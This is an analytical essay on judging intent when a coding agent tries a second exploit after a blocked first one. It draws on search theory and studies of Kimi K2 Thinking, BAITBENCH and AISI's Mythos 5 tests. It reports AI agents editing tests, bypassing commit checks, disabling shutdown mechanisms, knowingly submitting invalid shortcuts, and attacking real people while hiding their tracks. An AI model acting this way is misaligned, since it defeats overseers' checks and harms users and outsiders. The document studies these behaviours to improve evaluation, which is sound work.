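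The best way to measure how different the two routes are depends on which rival explanation the judge wants to test. If a cue may have prompted both exploits, the judge should check whether they draw on the same material in the transcript. If the agent may be acting from habit, it matters more whether the exploits use the same mechanism. If the agent may just be doing what it finds easy, the judge should compare the skills each exploit requires. If the exploits share an intermediate aim, such as making six figures agree, the agent may have been pursuing that aim and no further outcome.

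By these standards, special-casing is fairly similar to a direct edit. Switching to it after a direct edit is some evidence against a mere habit of changing test files. But both exploits use the same six figures and much the same skill, so the agent could still have tried them because of a cue or because they were easy.

### What published categories count as the same

Researchers who classify exploits also disagree about this pair. Thaman would class the direct edit as tampering and keep special-casing separate, as *The Verification Horizon* does. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, merged eleven datasets and put both "test modification" and "hardcoded lookup" under evaluation gaming. A judge using Thaman's categories would therefore say the shipping agent switched to a different kind of exploit, while one using the *RH-Detect* categories would say it tried the same kind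 twice.

Both schemes have six categories, so the number of categories doesn't explain the disagreement. Each scheme groups some exploits that the other separates. If the agent had changed the expected figures and then replaced the checker with one that always reports a pass, both changes would be tampering under Thaman's scheme. Quan and colleagues would probably class the first as evaluation gaming and the second as reward tampering, which covers changes to the code that computes the score.

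Finer categories still leave it unclear how different the two routes are. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides reward hacks into 54 subcategories in ten groups. The test-suite exploitation group includes both changing tests and targeting particular test cases, but hard-coded values also appear under degenerate implementations. Special-casing could therefore fall in the same group as the direct edit or in a different one.

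About 39% of the examples in that dataset have more than one label, and changing tests and targeting test cases overlap most often. A Claude model wrote the examples from instructions that included the list of categories, so the overlap is weak evidence that agents combine the two unprompted. Bercovich and colleagues also allow several labels, and their counts average about 1.8 labels per exploit. Two exploits can therefore share one label and differ on another.

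Some schemes sort exploits by what the agent takes advantage of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the scoring from gaps in the environment. Special-casing relies on a suite that tests only some parcels, and a direct edit relies on a file the agent can change. But the paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the scoring rules and the environment together define the task.

Wang and colleagues arrange their categories as an escalation, with rewriting tests at the highest level and gaming a benchmark two levels below. If special-casing belongs with benchmark gaming, the shipping agent moved down the scale, so a dissimilar second route can be milder than the first. Quan and colleagues, however, warn against reading their own categories as a scale of severity.

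These schemes help researchers count exploits and test detectors, but none was designed to show whether two exploits share a cause. A judge who reports that an agent "switched category" should name the scheme the categories come from and the rival explanation the switch is supposed to rule out.

### When similarity is no evidence

A difference between the two routes is most useful as evidence when the judge has no reruns and a specific cue or habit is a serious possibility. It can be more useful over several attempts. If the shipping agent went on from special-casing to overriding the checker, the aim of making six figures agree would no longer explain everything it did. The aim of getting the suite to pass would still explain it, but the agent could also be working through a list of ways to pass tests.

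When the block is narrow and a close alternative remains open, similarity between the two routes doesn't help distinguish an agent pursuing a goal from one following a habit. The first has good reason to take the alternative, and the second will probably take it too. One of the 2026 incidents discussed later is such a case, with a second attempt that closely resembled the first. Similarity matters more when the same obstacle stops both routes, because an agent that understood the obstacle would usually have skipped the second route.

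## Judging what the second route cost

We often judge how much someone wants something by how much effort they put into getting it. An agent that spends two minutes trying to edit a locked file may just be checking whether the edit works. If it then spends an hour building a second exploit, getting the test suite to pass seems to be a high priority for it. A judge can read the time spent from the timestamps in a transcript, without any reruns, which makes it tempting evidence.

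### The least that success must be worth

A short calculation makes the inference exact. Suppose that an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that success is worth V in the same units as c. On average the attempt brings in pV, so it is worth making only if pV is at least c. Dividing by p gives

V ≥ c/p

Someone who pays £3 for a one-in-ten chance of getting back a lost umbrella acts as if the umbrella were worth at least £30.

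We can measure an agent's effort in minutes of work. If the first exploit takes two minutes and has a 50% chance of success, an agent that tries it acts as if passing were worth at least four minutes of work. If the second takes an hour and has a 20% chance, an agent that tries it acts as if passing were worth at least 300 minutes. The second attempt is much better evidence that the agent puts a high value on passing.

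But honest work supports the same inference. An engineer who spends 90 minutes on a proper repair with a 90% chance of working acts as if a pass were worth at least 100 minutes. If the repair had only a 30% chance of working, the figure would be 300 minutes, the same as for the hour-long exploit. The user asked for a passing suite and presumably wanted the agent to take that request seriously.

The calculation also treats the hour as a single decision, but an agent usually decides one step at a time whether to continue. Suppose that at every minute the agent thinks it has a 5% chance of succeeding in the next one. Trying for another minute is then worthwhile if success is worth just 20 minutes of its time. After sixty failures, the agent has spent an hour without ever acting as if success were worth more than that. If its estimate were right, sixty failures in a row would happen only about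 5% of the time, so the agent has probably been too optimistic. When an agent struggles for a long time, as an OpenAI model did for an hour against a barrier in an incident discussed later, the reason may be repeated optimism and not that it cares greatly about the outcome.

### Why expensive routes come late

Even when the agent values success highly, a second exploit that takes a lot of effort may just be the next option to try. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the best order in which to try options that differ in cost and prospects. In its model, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. She pays a fee to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

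Weitzman gave each box an index, which he called its reservation price. It is the sum that, if Pandora already had it in hand, would leave her indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Suppose a box holds a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and costs c to open. If Pandora has z in hand and opens the box, she ends up with R if it succeeds and still has z if it fails. She is indifferent when

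z = pR + (1 − p)z − c

and solving for z gives

z = R − c/p

Weitzman's optimal policy is to open the box with the highest index next, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the index of every closed box. If Pandora has found nothing, she should go on only while some box has an index above zero, which means that R, the value of success, is greater than c/p.

In this invented example, the shipping agent values a passing suite at 400 minutes of work and has three candidates.

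| Candidate | Cost in minutes (c) | Chance of success (p) | c/p | Index (400 − c/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit one | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 396 |
| Honest fix | 90 | 0.9 | 100 | 300 |
| Exploit two | 60 | 0.2 | 300 | 100 |

The agent should try exploit one, then the honest fix, then exploit two. Candidates that take a long time and are unlikely to work come last by design. If the honest fix has also failed, spending an hour on exploit two is just the next step. Exploit one fails half the time and the honest fix a tenth of the time, so if the failures are independent, about 50 runs in every 1,000 will reach exploit two. A judge who sees only those 50 might think something unusual had happened in each.

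When every candidate brings the same prize, R doesn't affect the order in which the agent tries them, only how far down the list it goes. If R is 400 minutes, the agent would eventually try all three candidates. It would give up after the honest fix if R is 250, and after exploit one if R is 50. Spending a long time on the second route can therefore show that the agent was willing to go far down its list, but not that it had stopped following the list.

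By the same arithmetic, trying a doomed route counts against an agent's planning mainly when the route takes a lot of work. Suppose the agent gives regeneration a 5% chance of getting past the lock. If the command takes one minute, c/p is 20, which still ranks ahead of the honest fix. If the command takes an hour, c/p is 1,200 and the agent shouldn't try it at all.

The order is harder to guess when the prizes differ. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and takes one period, after which it yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and yields 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has the higher expected return. But with interest at 10% a period, omega has the higher index, about 58 against 56, so the company should research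 it first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) attributes a similar reversal to the information each box provides. A searcher who opened the apparently better box first would open the other one whatever she found, so she may as well start with the one whose contents could change her plans.

A coding agent's exploits can also differ in what they achieve. Special-casing six parcels passes only the present tests, whereas overriding the checker would also pass any tests the user adds next week. An agent trying to pass later tests as well might try the override early, even if it took longer and was less likely to work.

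### Passing over the honest fix

Suppose instead that the shipping agent goes straight from exploit one to exploit two, without trying the honest fix first. This departs from the order and loses 36 minutes on average. Trying the honest fix is worth 0.9 × 400 − 90, or 270 minutes. If the agent tries it first, there is also a 10% chance of having to go on to exploit two, which is worth 20 minutes, so the total is 272. In the opposite order, the agent gets 20 minutes from exploit two and has an 80% chance of going on to the honest fix, for a total of 236.

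Wanting a passing test suite doesn't explain why the agent tried a second exploit when the honest fix would have taken less work. An agent that had that goal and planned well would have turned to the honest fix, and so would an agent working down a list of options ordered by effort. If training set the order instead, the second exploit could easily be second on the list, and resampling would show whether it is.

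The agent may also have misjudged its chances. Exploit two would look better than the honest fix if the agent thought the exploit had more than a 60% chance of working, which is three times the true figure. It would also look better if the agent gave the honest fix less than a 30% chance, or expected it to take more than four and a half hours. An agent that has already failed several times to repair the function might well be that pessimistic. The judge has to use the estimates the agent could have made at the time, before anyone knew how the attempts would turn out.

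A judge could get those estimates by rerunning the task and having the agent write down, before it chooses, how long each candidate would take and how likely it is to work. If it gives exploit two a 70% chance, it misjudged the odds. Asking for estimates may change the agent's behaviour, though. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. Kimi often hard-coded the answers to the practice problems it had been given. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this, it stopped, and they concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement. If the shipping agent stops choosing exploit two once it has to give estimates, poor judgement is a good explanation for its behaviour too.

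A deadline can reverse the order even if the agent makes no error. If the agent has 70 minutes left, it can't finish a 90-minute repair but can finish a 60-minute exploit. Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't hold when the searcher can open only some of the boxes. In his example, alpha is the better choice if the company can research only one technology.

He also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, which is false when one lock blocks two exploits. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best order under a large class of learning rules. An agent that learns from a failure can therefore recalculate the reservation prices and try the option with the highest one, and this re-scoring is hard to tell from replanning. The judge should use the reservation prices as they stood after the failure.

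Another assumption is that the searcher must open a box before taking what is in it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that when the searcher may take a box unopened, both the order of opening boxes and the stopping point can change. A coding agent has this option when it can hand in a repair without running the tests. Skipping the tests saves effort, so having the option may change which repairs are worth testing.

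Another simple explanation is that the agent considers only time and ignores probability. Exploit two takes 60 minutes and the honest fix takes 90, so an agent that picks the shorter job will choose exploit two, even though it is the worse choice overall. The hour spent on it looks like determination, but the agent could simply be avoiding another half hour of work.

A judge should consider these explanations before concluding that the agent preferred to cheat. A preference could produce the departure only if an honest pass were worth less than 200 minutes to the agent and a pass by exploit were worth 400. Such a preference would be alarming, and it would be odd in an agent that only wanted the suite to pass.

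### Whether an hour costs an agent anything

All these calculations assume that time spent working is a cost to the agent. An hour's work tires a person and takes time from other things. An AI agent has no other activities to give up, and the user pays for its computing time. If nothing in the agent's training or instructions makes long runs worse for it than short ones, c is zero however long the transcript is. The bound then implies only that success is worth at least zero to the agent. The order of the attempts is also uninformative, because a bad order doesn't leave the agent worse off.

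Time can still matter to an agent. It may have a limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so a long attempt leaves fewer for later ones. The user may have asked for a quick answer. Training may have penalised long runs, or the model may have picked up a tendency to avoid tedious work from human writing. The judge should look for a stated budget and check how much of it was left. Using 60 minutes sacrifices far more of the agent's other options when only 70 minutes remain than when it has several days.

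Clock time can also be a poor measure of effort. If the agent spent 50 of the 60 minutes waiting for a slow test suite, it may have taken only three or four steps. Another agent might write hundreds of lines of code in five minutes. The judge should try to count whatever the agent's behaviour responds to, which could be tokens, tool calls or the number of files it has to change.

The best way to find out whether the amount of work affects what an agent does is to vary it. All thirteen models cheated more often on Thaman's harder tasks, which suggests that the length of honest work does have an effect. Difficulty can also determine whether an agent carries out an attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that some models mainly cited practical barriers when they stopped short of an unauthorised attack, while others cited its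 scope or the harm it would do. An agent stopped only by practical barriers may well go further when the route is easier.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The most detailed study of effort as a motive is about Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. The study is one of six in *Model Incrimination*, and the researchers briefly describe its simplest experiments in the accompanying forensics post.

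They gave the model a small job in an existing software library. It had to set up a type checker, a program that looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number should be. The checker had to run automatically before every commit, the step that saves a change to the project's history. The model also had to add a small marker file and commit it. But the library already contained many type errors, so the newly installed checker blocked the model's commit.

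The model could fix all the errors and then commit, or it could bypass the check, which violated the instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it often remarked that fixing the errors "would be a lot of work" or argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The workaround was the model's first exploit, not its second, because the blocked commit was a legitimate step. The case is still relevant to rerouting because the model was blocked and had to choose between a long legitimate route and a short illegitimate one.

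The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood what the user wanted. If it was avoiding work, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer type errors to fix. They reduced the number of errors, and its use of the workaround fell smoothly. If the model had mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation as if someone else were doing the job, but it never did.

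The falling rate is good evidence that the amount of honest work mattered. It doesn't fully separate effort from the chance of success, because a model with fewer errors to fix is also more likely to fix them all. In Weitzman's terms, having fewer errors both lowers c (the effort) and raises p (the chance of success). The remarks about a lot of work favour effort as the explanation. A stronger test would add errors that are tedious to fix but certain to be fixable, such as the same one-word correction in 300 places.

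The third-person test is weaker. A commenter on the post by Aditya and Gerson pointed out that Kimi K2 Thinking treated cheating as legitimate in one framing and unacceptable in another, and doubted that there was any fixed fact about what the model "really thinks". If the commenter is right, the model's sensible answers about somebody else's commit don't show what it believed while working on its own.

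The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that if it knew, it would try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch a workaround. If the model was covering up, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing all the errors, but the researchers never saw this.

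They allowed that the model might have suspected a test, found the choice of review confusing, or known that the workaround was wrong but been unwilling to go as far as concealing it. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they could easily be wrong. This seems a fair reading. People who cut corners at work often know that their manager would object but don't try to hide it, so the absence of a cover-up is weak evidence of what the model knew.

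The main lesson for a judge is that a model can avoid effort even though it never gets tired. If a model like this one tries a second exploit that takes little work, its tendency to save work is enough to explain the choice. That tendency explains a laborious second exploit less well, especially if the honest fix would have been quicker. But other models may not share it. The same researchers found that exploits were strategic in the leading models and not in weaker ones, so a judge would have to repeat the test on the model in question.

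The test is easy to adapt to the shipping agent. The judge restores the project to the moment after the first exploit failed and varies how much work the honest fix needs, from a 90-minute rewrite to correcting a single number. If the agent tries the second exploit less often as the fix gets shorter, it was probably avoiding work. If it still chooses an hour-long exploit when the fix takes two minutes, neither avoiding work nor a good ordering of candidates can explain the choice.

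### Measuring influence and choice

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that measures how well the agent's choices helped bring about a particular event, instead of counting minutes. The method is meant to help investigators decide whether a machine caused harm intentionally or by accident. It describes the situation as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

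For any state, a computer can then work out the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that any reasonable way of acting would give. The difference between them is the scope of agency, which measures how much influence the agent had. The intention-quotient places the agent's own conduct between the two extremes:

intention-quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The quotient is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring the event about and 0 if it did everything it could to prevent it. For a sequence of states, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to states in which the agent had more influence.

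Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing, on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. They required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, because on that road it could have done little to change the outcome. They varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution to produce similar scenarios in which the car had more control. With 21 scenarios, the scope reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which they counted as evidence of intention. Of two other driving programs, one scored 0.14 and the other 0.53, which left the question open for the second program even after 100 scenarios.

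The method is useful here because it requires the judge to name the event. Suppose the shipping agent has time for one more attempt after exploit one, and chooses exploit two. If the event is a passing suite, the honest fix gives the highest probability, 0.9, and giving up gives the lowest, 0. Exploit two gives 0.2, so the scope is 0.9 and the quotient is about 0.22. By the thresholds used for the car, this is evidence that the agent was not trying to make the suite pass. If the event is a suite that passes while the charges are still wrong, exploit two gives the highest probability, so the quotient is 1, but the scope is only 0.2, which is too low for any conclusion.

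The first result is hard to believe of an agent that has just spent an hour trying to get the suite to pass. It arises because the calculation uses the true probabilities, whereas the agent may have thought that exploit two would probably work. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't include the agent's beliefs, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also ignores effort, so it can't be used to identify an agent that accepted a lower chance of success to save half an hour.

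The quotient can also be high for a side effect. A driver who speeds to arrive early makes a collision more likely, and could get a high quotient for collisions without aiming at one. Likewise, an agent that takes the easiest way to pass may get a high quotient for wrong charges only because that way leaves the charges wrong. A high quotient also doesn't show whether the agent worked out its choices or took them from a ready-made list, since a well-ordered list can produce nearly optimal choices too.

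The method is hard to apply to a coding agent because it needs a correct model of the environment that covers everything relevant. Building one is feasible for a car and a crossing but much harder for a whole software project. A judge can still approximate the figures for one decision by resampling, and can also look for scenarios in which the agent has more influence, as the method does.

Suppose the judge changes the shipping project so that exploit two still takes an hour but works 80% of the time, while the honest fix takes 20 minutes and works 90% of the time. The scope for a pass with wrong charges is now 0.8. If 15 of 20 reruns choose exploit two, the probability of such a pass is 0.6 and the quotient is 0.75, just enough to count as evidence of intention. Saving effort can't explain that choice, because the honest fix is now quicker and more likely to work, though a habit of exploiting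 still could. If nearly all the reruns choose the honest fix instead, the hour spent on exploit two in the original incident probably had more to do with the length of the repair.

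## Judging whether the second route was disfavoured or forbidden

An agent's use of a forbidden second route is more direct evidence of intent than its use of one that is very different from the first or takes far more work. Honest engineers also change methods and put in long hours. But an engineer who uses a method her manager told her not to use probably knows he would object, and that kind of knowledge separates misalignment from a mistake.

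An AI agent that takes a forbidden route may not have understood that it was forbidden. The instruction forbidding it may have dropped out of the agent's transcript by the time it acted. The agent may have read the instruction without seeing that it covered the route. Or it may have thought that another instruction, such as making the test suite pass, mattered more. A judge has to rule out these explanations before treating the violation as deliberate.

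### Four effects of a "no"

When the shipping agent tries to overwrite the six expected figures, it may get an error message because the suite reads another copy, find that the file is locked, or come across an instruction from the user, "Do not change the expected values."

Any of these can change the agent's remaining candidates in four ways. It may remove every exploit, if the agent concludes that only correct charges are acceptable. It may remove one route and leave the others unchanged. It may lower the rank of all exploits without removing any, so that the agent returns to honest work but keeps the exploits as fallbacks. Or the agent may treat it as a fault to work around rather than as a "no". The table shows what the agent would do next in each case, leaving aside the regeneration command.

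| Effect on the candidates | Error message | Locked file | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every exploit | Repairs the function | Repairs the function and may mention the lock | Repairs the function, or reports that six tests still fail |
| Strikes out one route | Special-cases the parcels | Special-cases the parcels | Special-cases the parcels |
| Lowers the rank of exploits | Returns to the repair, and special-cases if it fails | Returns to the repair, and special-cases if it fails | Returns to the repair, and special-cases if it fails |
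| Is not taken as a "no" | Finds the other copy and edits it | Unlocks the file and edits it | Edits the figures anyway |

The same action can mean different things in different columns. The error message doesn't reflect anyone's wishes, so an agent that special-cases after seeing it has learned nothing new about what the user wants. After the instruction, special-casing follows the user's wording but defeats the purpose. Editing the figures anyway is open disobedience if the agent read the instruction.

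A judge who can rerun the agent should try all three responses and compare the results. If the agent special-cases in 45% of runs after the error message and 45% after the instruction, the instruction did no more than close one route. If the rate drops to 5% after the instruction, the agent usually takes the instruction to cover special-casing, even though it doesn't mention it. Special-casing in the original incident would then be harder to excuse, but that incident could still have been one of the few runs in which the agent didn't read the instruction that way.

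Removing exploits and lowering their rank are easy to confuse. In the earlier invented ranking for the shipping project, 16 of 200 runs special-cased the parcels, 20 kept repairing the function, and the rest changed the expected values by hand or with the regeneration command. If the instruction rules out only those changes, under Luce's rule we would expect special-casing in 16 out of 36 runs, or 44%. If it also cuts the weight of special-casing to a tenth, the share falls to 1.6 out of 21.6, or about 7%. At that rate, there is about a one in five chance that 20 reruns would include no special-casing, and the judge might conclude that the agent had given up exploits altogether. With 60 reruns, the chance of seeing no special-casing falls to about 1%.

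The test is more informative if the honest repair fails too. An agent that has ruled out its exploits can then only keep trying honest repairs or tell the user, while one that merely disfavours them may return to them. The setting also matters, since stricter wording reduced GPT-5's exploits far more on Zhong and colleagues' simpler tasks than on their set of real bugs.

### Ranked low or forbidden

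An agent may disfavour a route that nobody has forbidden, or favour one that is forbidden, so a judge should check for preference and prohibition separately. The judge can find out whether the agent disfavoured the second route by resampling from before the first exploit. To find out whether the route was forbidden, the judge should look for a prohibition in the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions and the project's documentation, and check that the agent could still read it when it acted.

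A judge can infer little about what the model knew from a low rank without knowing the reason for it. Special-casing might make up only 2% of first attempts because training has taught the model that users object to it. But it might also be rare because it is tedious or because the model has seldom seen it done, and neither of those reasons has to do with the user's wishes.

The judge can test whether the route was disfavoured or forbidden by rerunning the task with a user message that says special-casing is acceptable for this release. If the share of runs that special-case rises from 2% to 40%, the agent was probably holding back because it expected an objection. If the share stays near 2%, the route was probably just unattractive. Permission also brings the route to the agent's attention, so a second set of reruns should mention special-casing without permitting it.

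People leave many prohibitions unstated. Someone hiring a locksmith doesn't tell him not to burgle the neighbours, and developers train models partly so that users don't have to list everything they object to. When no instruction covers the second route, the permission test is the best substitute because it shows whether the agent behaves as though a rule forbade that route.

### Cheating with an honest route open

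An agent that cheats after exhausting its honest options may have done so only because it had nothing else left to try. That explanation doesn't apply if the agent knew an honest route was still open. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents choose an exploit when they don't need one.

The researchers gave seven agents machine-learning tasks in which each sample had 50 numerical features and a target to predict. Each agent repeatedly edited its program, scored it on a public test set and recorded the result. The researchers held back a second test set on which the exploit didn't work, so a large gap between the two scores showed that an agent had used it.

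In one task, the samples came in groups, like several readings from the same device, and the target was

target = learnable signal + group offset + noise

The signal and the offset each accounted for about 40% of the variation in the target, and noise for the other 20%. Without the exploit, a model can learn only the signal, so it leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. But every group in the public test set also had four samples in the training data. An agent could average those samples' targets to recover most of the offset and bring the unexplained share down towards 20%. This doesn't work for a new group, which has no samples in the training data.

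In another task, each public test sample had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so the agent could look up the answer. In the last task, the labels were random, so no honest method could do better than 50%. The right response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

Two AI judges examined the runs and on average classed 57.1% as reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. The rate was 82.5% on the grouped samples and 72.5% on the near-copies, but only 16.3% on the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People who checked 25 mostly difficult cases agreed with each judge on 19.

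With the standard prompt, these figures are weak evidence that the agents knew they were doing wrong. The prompt asked for the lowest error they could get. It banned training on the test answers, but not looking up a group in the training data. A user who will only make predictions about the same devices might want the agent to use that lookup.

For half the runs, though, Prasad and colleagues added a validity rule. It named leakage, duplication and entity overlap (the grouped samples), and stated that a better score from any of them did not count as success. Agents were instructed to drop such experiments and report the problem. The rate of reward hacking fell by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, and four agents showed no significant change. DeepSeek V4 Pro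 cheated 8.3 points more often with the rule, though chance could explain the increase.

The researchers also paired runs on the same data with and without the rule. The agent cheated under the standard prompt in 337 pairs, and in 282 of these (84%) it also cheated under the rule. That share would have been close to zero if the rule had made the agent exclude every kind of exploit. The rule seems to have made GPT-5.4 rank exploits lower among its options, and it had little measurable effect on most of the other models.

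The agents' comments did change. Prasad and colleagues could compare them in 238 of the pairs in which the agent cheated both times. The share of runs that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, while the share that called it invalid or questionable rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. So in about 63 runs, the agent had instructions to drop such methods, recognised that its method was suspect, and submitted it anyway. These runs are the study's strongest evidence that an agent cheated knowingly.

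Prasad and colleagues concluded more broadly that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. Their figures for both prompts together are less striking. Of the 681 runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, 92.4% showed some awareness, but this includes general remarks about whether the result would carry over to new data. The agent explicitly questioned the method in only 16.6% of the runs. In 42.7%, it described the shortcut and counted it as an achievement, which suggests that it either didn't expect an objection or didn't consider one. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned the method in 1.1%. The AI model that made these classifications was also one of the seven agents tested.

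Asking agents to judge their own experiments didn't reduce cheating either. In another condition, four of the agents had to mark each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and were told never to keep one they had marked invalid. They cheated in 56.3% of runs with at least one recorded experiment, compared with 55.6% without the marking. A similar demand had stopped Kimi K2 Thinking from hard-coding answers, but since it didn't work here, it can't be relied on as a test of poor judgement in other models.

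None of these agents was rerouting, because no exploit had failed. But the results show that an exploit can remain among the first options an agent would try even after the user has described it and ruled it out. If the shipping agent is like most of these models, its second exploit could be forbidden and still be the next option it would try.

### When clearer wording ends the violation

In other studies, models stopped committing violations that looked deliberate once the researchers improved the instructions. Singh, for example, told Gemini 3 Pro to use only one specified tool, and the model broke the restriction when that tool was corrupted, which could easily pass for deception. The model stopped breaking the rule when the instructions also said what to do if the tool didn't work.

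Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. Others had seen this as a sign of self-preservation, but the two researchers found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first.

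In both set-ups, the model couldn't fully follow all its instructions at once. Gemini 3 Pro could not do its job with a broken tool, and the other models could not finish the problems after shutting down. The violation shows which instruction the model put first, but not that it knew the user would have wanted the opposite.

An agent that stops when the wording improves may still have been at fault. It may have used the unclear wording as an excuse to finish its task, and stopped once the excuse was gone. A clarified instruction is also usually longer and more emphatic, and the emphasis alone may have stopped the agent. To test the effect of emphasis on the shipping agent, a judge could run two sets of reruns. In one, the user repeats "Do not change the expected values" in stronger terms. In the other, the user adds, "If you can't correct the charges, leave the tests failing and tell me which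 ones." If only the added sentence stops the special-casing, the agent probably lacked guidance about what to do when the repair failed.

It isn't clear why the validity rule had so little effect by comparison, since it also told agents what to do. One likely reason is that an agent has to notice a leak in its own work before the rule applies, whereas allowing a shutdown takes no such judgement. That can't explain the runs in which the agent did notice a leak.

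Small samples may also have made some fixes look better than they were. Before building their benchmark, Prasad and colleagues added a line to another task asking the agent to log its experiments. The agent cheated in two of three runs without the line and in none of three with it. Even if the line had no effect, both cheating runs would fall in the group without it 20% of the time. The agents in the main study were all told to log their experiments, and they cheated in more than half their runs. If a new instruction ends the shipping agent's exploits in three reruns, the judge needs more evidence before blaming the old one.

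### Overstepping in the AISI tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran into these problems in tests in July 2026. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and AISI ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

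In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it.

AISI misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But AISI found that in other runs agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so a belief that no honest route existed can't explain every case. The task could still be hard with the right instructions, and an agent may have thought the intended solution was unlikely to work. A judge would need to see how much of that solution the agent had tried.

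No one had expressly forbidden what the agents did. AISI acknowledges that it didn't tell them not to use the internet against outsiders or engage in social engineering (manipulating people to get access). It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers who read the incident differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, emphasised that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when those looked useful. Mitchell's explanation works well for attacks on the simulated network, which the task called for. It is less convincing for lying to a stranger outside that network, because few people who set a hacking exercise would think they had to rule that out.

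The agent also received an explicit objection during the run. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered returning under a new identity. In the table's terms, the challenge removed one identity from the agent's options but not the attack itself. The editing is good evidence that the agent understood the objection. By contrast, researchers looked for a cover-up of Kimi K2 Thinking's workaround and found none. But if the agent that edited its activity thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it may have thought the same of the concealment, and AISI could not be certain what it believed.

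Replaying the transcript helps show how highly an agent ranked a route among its options. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. At that point, the attack was far from a last resort for Mythos 5, however strongly its developers would have disapproved. For at least some of the other models, it was a disfavoured route, and the same act by one of them would have needed more explanation.

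### What the agent wrote about permission

An agent's written reasoning is often the only direct evidence of what it knew. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how far to trust it in simulated copies of the AISI evaluation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions, then let it carry on in some runs and asked it in others whether going ahead would be harmful. The model frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

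They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. While attacking, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

It is hard to know which of these statements to believe. The model's answer to a direct question shows that it can work out that the attack is harmful, but the question may have prompted the thought. The reasoning it wrote during the attack is closer to the decision, but may have been biased towards carrying on. If Mythos 5 had simply been confused, it should sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one. The Indian Express reports that it never gave an incorrect justification of that kind, and that AISI saw evidence of this bias, known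 as motivated reasoning.

A judge can use the same comparison on the shipping agent by collecting the reruns in which it misreads the user's instructions. If misreadings were equally likely to permit or forbid an exploit, twelve out of twelve would permit one by chance about once in four thousand cases. The two kinds of error may not be equally likely, because an agent has more reason to discuss the limits of its instructions when it is already considering something doubtful.

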